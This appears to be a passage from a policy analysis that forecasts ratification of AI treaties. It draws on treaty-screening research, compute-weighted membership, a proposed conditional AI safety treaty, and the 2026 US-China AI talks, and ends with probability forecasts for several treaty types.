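AI treaties might compete with each other more than environmental treaties usually do. The studies that Bellelli and colleagues survey all assume that a country's decision on one treaty doesn't affect its decision on another. They think this is usually reasonable but point out that two agreements can address the same problem in competing ways. If China and the Council of Europe each promoted an AI treaty, a government that joined one might have less reason to join the other. Past ratification rates would then overestimate how many governments would join either one.

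### The states that join first

A treaty's early members are also an unusual group, which affects how fast it will grow and how much it will achieve. Political scientists have debated this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and similar transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that members that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

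von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise caused the difference. A drug trial would be worthless if people chose for themselves whether to take the drug, because sick people would choose it more often than healthy ones. Governments choose their treaties in the same way. In roughly the four years before they accepted Article VIII, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Much of the change had therefore happened before the legal duty began.

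Von Stein then tried to adjust for factors that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. On this estimate, selection explained between 31% and 95% of the treaty's apparent effect. The promise still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, but had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that the article works mainly by screening countries. The IMF usually encourages a country to accept the article only once it has removed its restrictions, so the entry process keeps out governments that would break the rule.

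Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both attract governments that are likely to comply and influence what they do after joining. A government that expects to keep a promise is more likely to make it, and may then try harder to keep it because its reputation is at stake. It might also have lifted its restrictions early because it planned to join, in which case the treaty partly caused the change.

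They also reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection. This raised the first-year effect from 9.8 to 13.7 points and the second-year effect from 12.9 to 16.4. Most of the gap between von Stein's results and the original ones therefore came from other choices, such as how each model handled time. They also found a more basic fault in that one variable in the model predicts almost perfectly which countries have joined, so the estimates would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. Their own method, which compares members with similar non-members, gave effects close to the original ones.

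The statistical criticism is persuasive, so 95% is probably much too high. But both sides agree that governments do not join at random, and that alone can make a forecast wrong. Suppose 60 states may join a treaty. Twenty are willing and each has a 20% chance of joining in any year, while 40 are reluctant and each has a 2% chance. About five join in the first year, or 8% of those that had not yet joined. After ten years nearly all the willing states have joined, and only about one more state joins in the following year, or 3% of those remaining. A forecast based on the first year would be far too high, even though no government had become less willing to join.

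Screening also affects what we can infer from the number of parties. A state must show a draft law before it can join the Budapest Convention, much as the IMF waits for states to remove restrictions. Joining a treaty with no such test, like the Malabo Convention, is weaker evidence of how a new member will behave.

### Counting states and weighing them

The number of countries that join an agreement to limit the most capable AI systems is nearly irrelevant to its success, because only a few countries host companies that can build them. Membership is a reasonable measure of success for a treaty on rights or development, since each new party protects more people whatever other countries do.

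Weapons treaties have the same problem, because many of the states outside them possess the weapons in question, as Karlas notes.

An AI agreement could weight each country by its share of the world's AI computing power. In a hypothetical example, country A has 60%, country B has 20%, and 20 smaller countries have 1% each.

| Who joins | Share of countries | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
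| The 20 smaller countries | 91% | 20% |
| A and B | 9% | 80% |
| A and the 20 smaller countries | 95% | 80% |

A treaty with two members could therefore cover 80% of the computing power, while one with 20 members could cover only 20%. The last two rows show a limit of the weighted measure. Both cover 80%, but in the last row country B can use all of its chips to train whatever it likes. If 20% of the world's computing power is enough to build a dangerous system, that treaty may fail despite its high coverage.

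Computing power is also an imperfect weight. An American company might own chips in a Gulf state, and both governments could claim to control those chips. Better algorithms let developers train the same model with less computing power, so a country with a small share today could matter more in a few years.

Governments have used weighted ratification thresholds before. To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed ratifications from at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, as Fredriksson and colleagues explain. Governments adopted it in December 2015 and it took effect by November 2016, so a weighted threshold need not delay a treaty for long. But each country wrote its own emissions pledge, and the agreement does not oblige it to meet that pledge. Governments would find it harder to accept a treaty that could halt their countries' most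 valuable AI projects.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty of this kind, which would require audits of the model, information security and risk management for any developer that wanted to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine the model during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The paper calls this a conditional treaty because development pauses only if the institutes make that judgement. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian systems.

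The institutes would also set and revise the computing threshold, so the treaty itself would not have to specify a number that experts disagree on. Other proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Under the proposal, the United States and China would both have to be parties for the treaty to work, but it specifies no number of ratifications. The usual calculation doesn't apply because two particular governments have no meaningful ratification rate. The chance that both join depends on how closely their decisions are linked. If each has a 30% chance of joining, the chance that both join is 9% if they decide independently and 30% if each joins only when the other does.

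A conditional treaty should be easier to ratify than an immediate ban. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe could expect that the institutes would never order a pause, so the treaty would require little of it. But this also makes ratification a weaker sign of what the government will do later, because the main burden would begin only when an institute told a leading company to stop, perhaps years after the treaty had taken effect. In von Stein's terms, the treaty would do little screening at entry, because governments could join without giving up much at the start.

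The pause also depends on judging whether a model is safe, which current tests can't certify, according to the review. An institute might be allowed to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country. China would then have to trust the American institute's verdict on American models, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese models. When the review appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

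The United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. They also planned a separate meeting on AI, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said the two countries would use the dialogue, due in Shenzhen in November, to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

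In Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Shared testing methods would help with the conditional treaty's biggest technical weakness, so the talks are more relevant to it than a general declaration would be. But leaders can agree to an alert channel without asking a legislature, and it commits neither country to stopping anything. A binding pause would require a treaty text, inspections that both militaries could tolerate, and approval by two-thirds of the US Senate. In a 2016 study of 220 environmental treaties and 162 countries, summarised by Bellelli and colleagues, Spilker and Koubi found that countries were less likely to ratify if their constitutions required more than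 a simple majority in parliament.

### Forecasts

If states ratify the AI Framework Convention at the full pace from the Budapest comparison, the chance of at least four more ratifications by the end of 2029 is about 95%. At half that pace, it is about 53%. Weighting the two equally gives 74%. The true figure should be slightly lower, because three of the four must come from Council of Europe members and the United States is unlikely to ratify soon. The other forecasts below rest on fewer precedents and more judgement.

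| Type of treaty | Forecast | Observations that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Framework Convention | About a 15% chance of a fifth ratification by the end of 2027, and about 70% by the end of 2029 | Two Council of Europe members ratify by mid-2027 (sooner), or no state has ratified by the end of 2028 (much later) |
| Global treaty on AI principles or development, needing 40 ratifications | In force three to twelve years after it opens | More than 15 ratifications in the first two years, or fewer than five in the first four |
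| African treaty on AI and rights, needing 15 ratifications | Three to nine years if it takes effect, with about a one in three chance that it never does | A fund or market access for members only, which could cut the wait to between one and three years |
| Binding limits on frontier AI that include the United States and China | About a 5% chance of being in force by the end of 2029 | The two governments publish a draft text, or let each other's inspectors into a data centre |

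If no state has ratified the AI convention by the end of 2028, the Budapest comparison will have failed. The chance of this is less than 1% if states ratify at the Budapest Convention's pace, and only about 7% at half that pace. A sudden jump in membership would be weaker evidence if it came only from the European Union's 27 members joining separately.

The forecast range for a global AI treaty to gain 40 ratifications runs from under three years, as with the UN convention on organised crime, to nearly twelve, as with the Budapest Convention. The UN Cybercrime Convention should show which is the better guide. If it has 40 ratifications by the end of 2028, governments can still move quickly on a broad technology treaty. If it has fewer than ten by then, the forecast for a similar AI treaty should move towards twelve years or more.

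The African forecast's shorter wait is the typical time for African Union treaties that took effect, and its longer wait is the time the Malabo Convention took. The chance of failure is a rough estimate based on the share of African Union treaties that were not in force in 2025, some of which were still new. A treaty that gave its members computing power or cheaper access to AI models should instead be compared with the free trade agreement, unless governments disliked its obligations as much as those on free movement.

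The 5% estimate for frontier AI is a judgement, and someone equally well informed could reasonably say 1% or 15%. It is low because the UN took five years to get from a resolution to an agreed text on cybercrime, and only three years remain until the end of 2029. If in 2027 the United States and China announced formal negotiations on limits, perhaps 20% would be fairer. A serious AI accident could change the odds much faster, but the history of the cybercrime and data treaties includes no comparable event from which to estimate the effect.

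If the United States and China did ratify such an agreement, many other states might follow within a few years, especially if only members could buy advanced chips. A hundred smaller states joining first would barely change the 5% estimate, because their decisions are weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing will accept.
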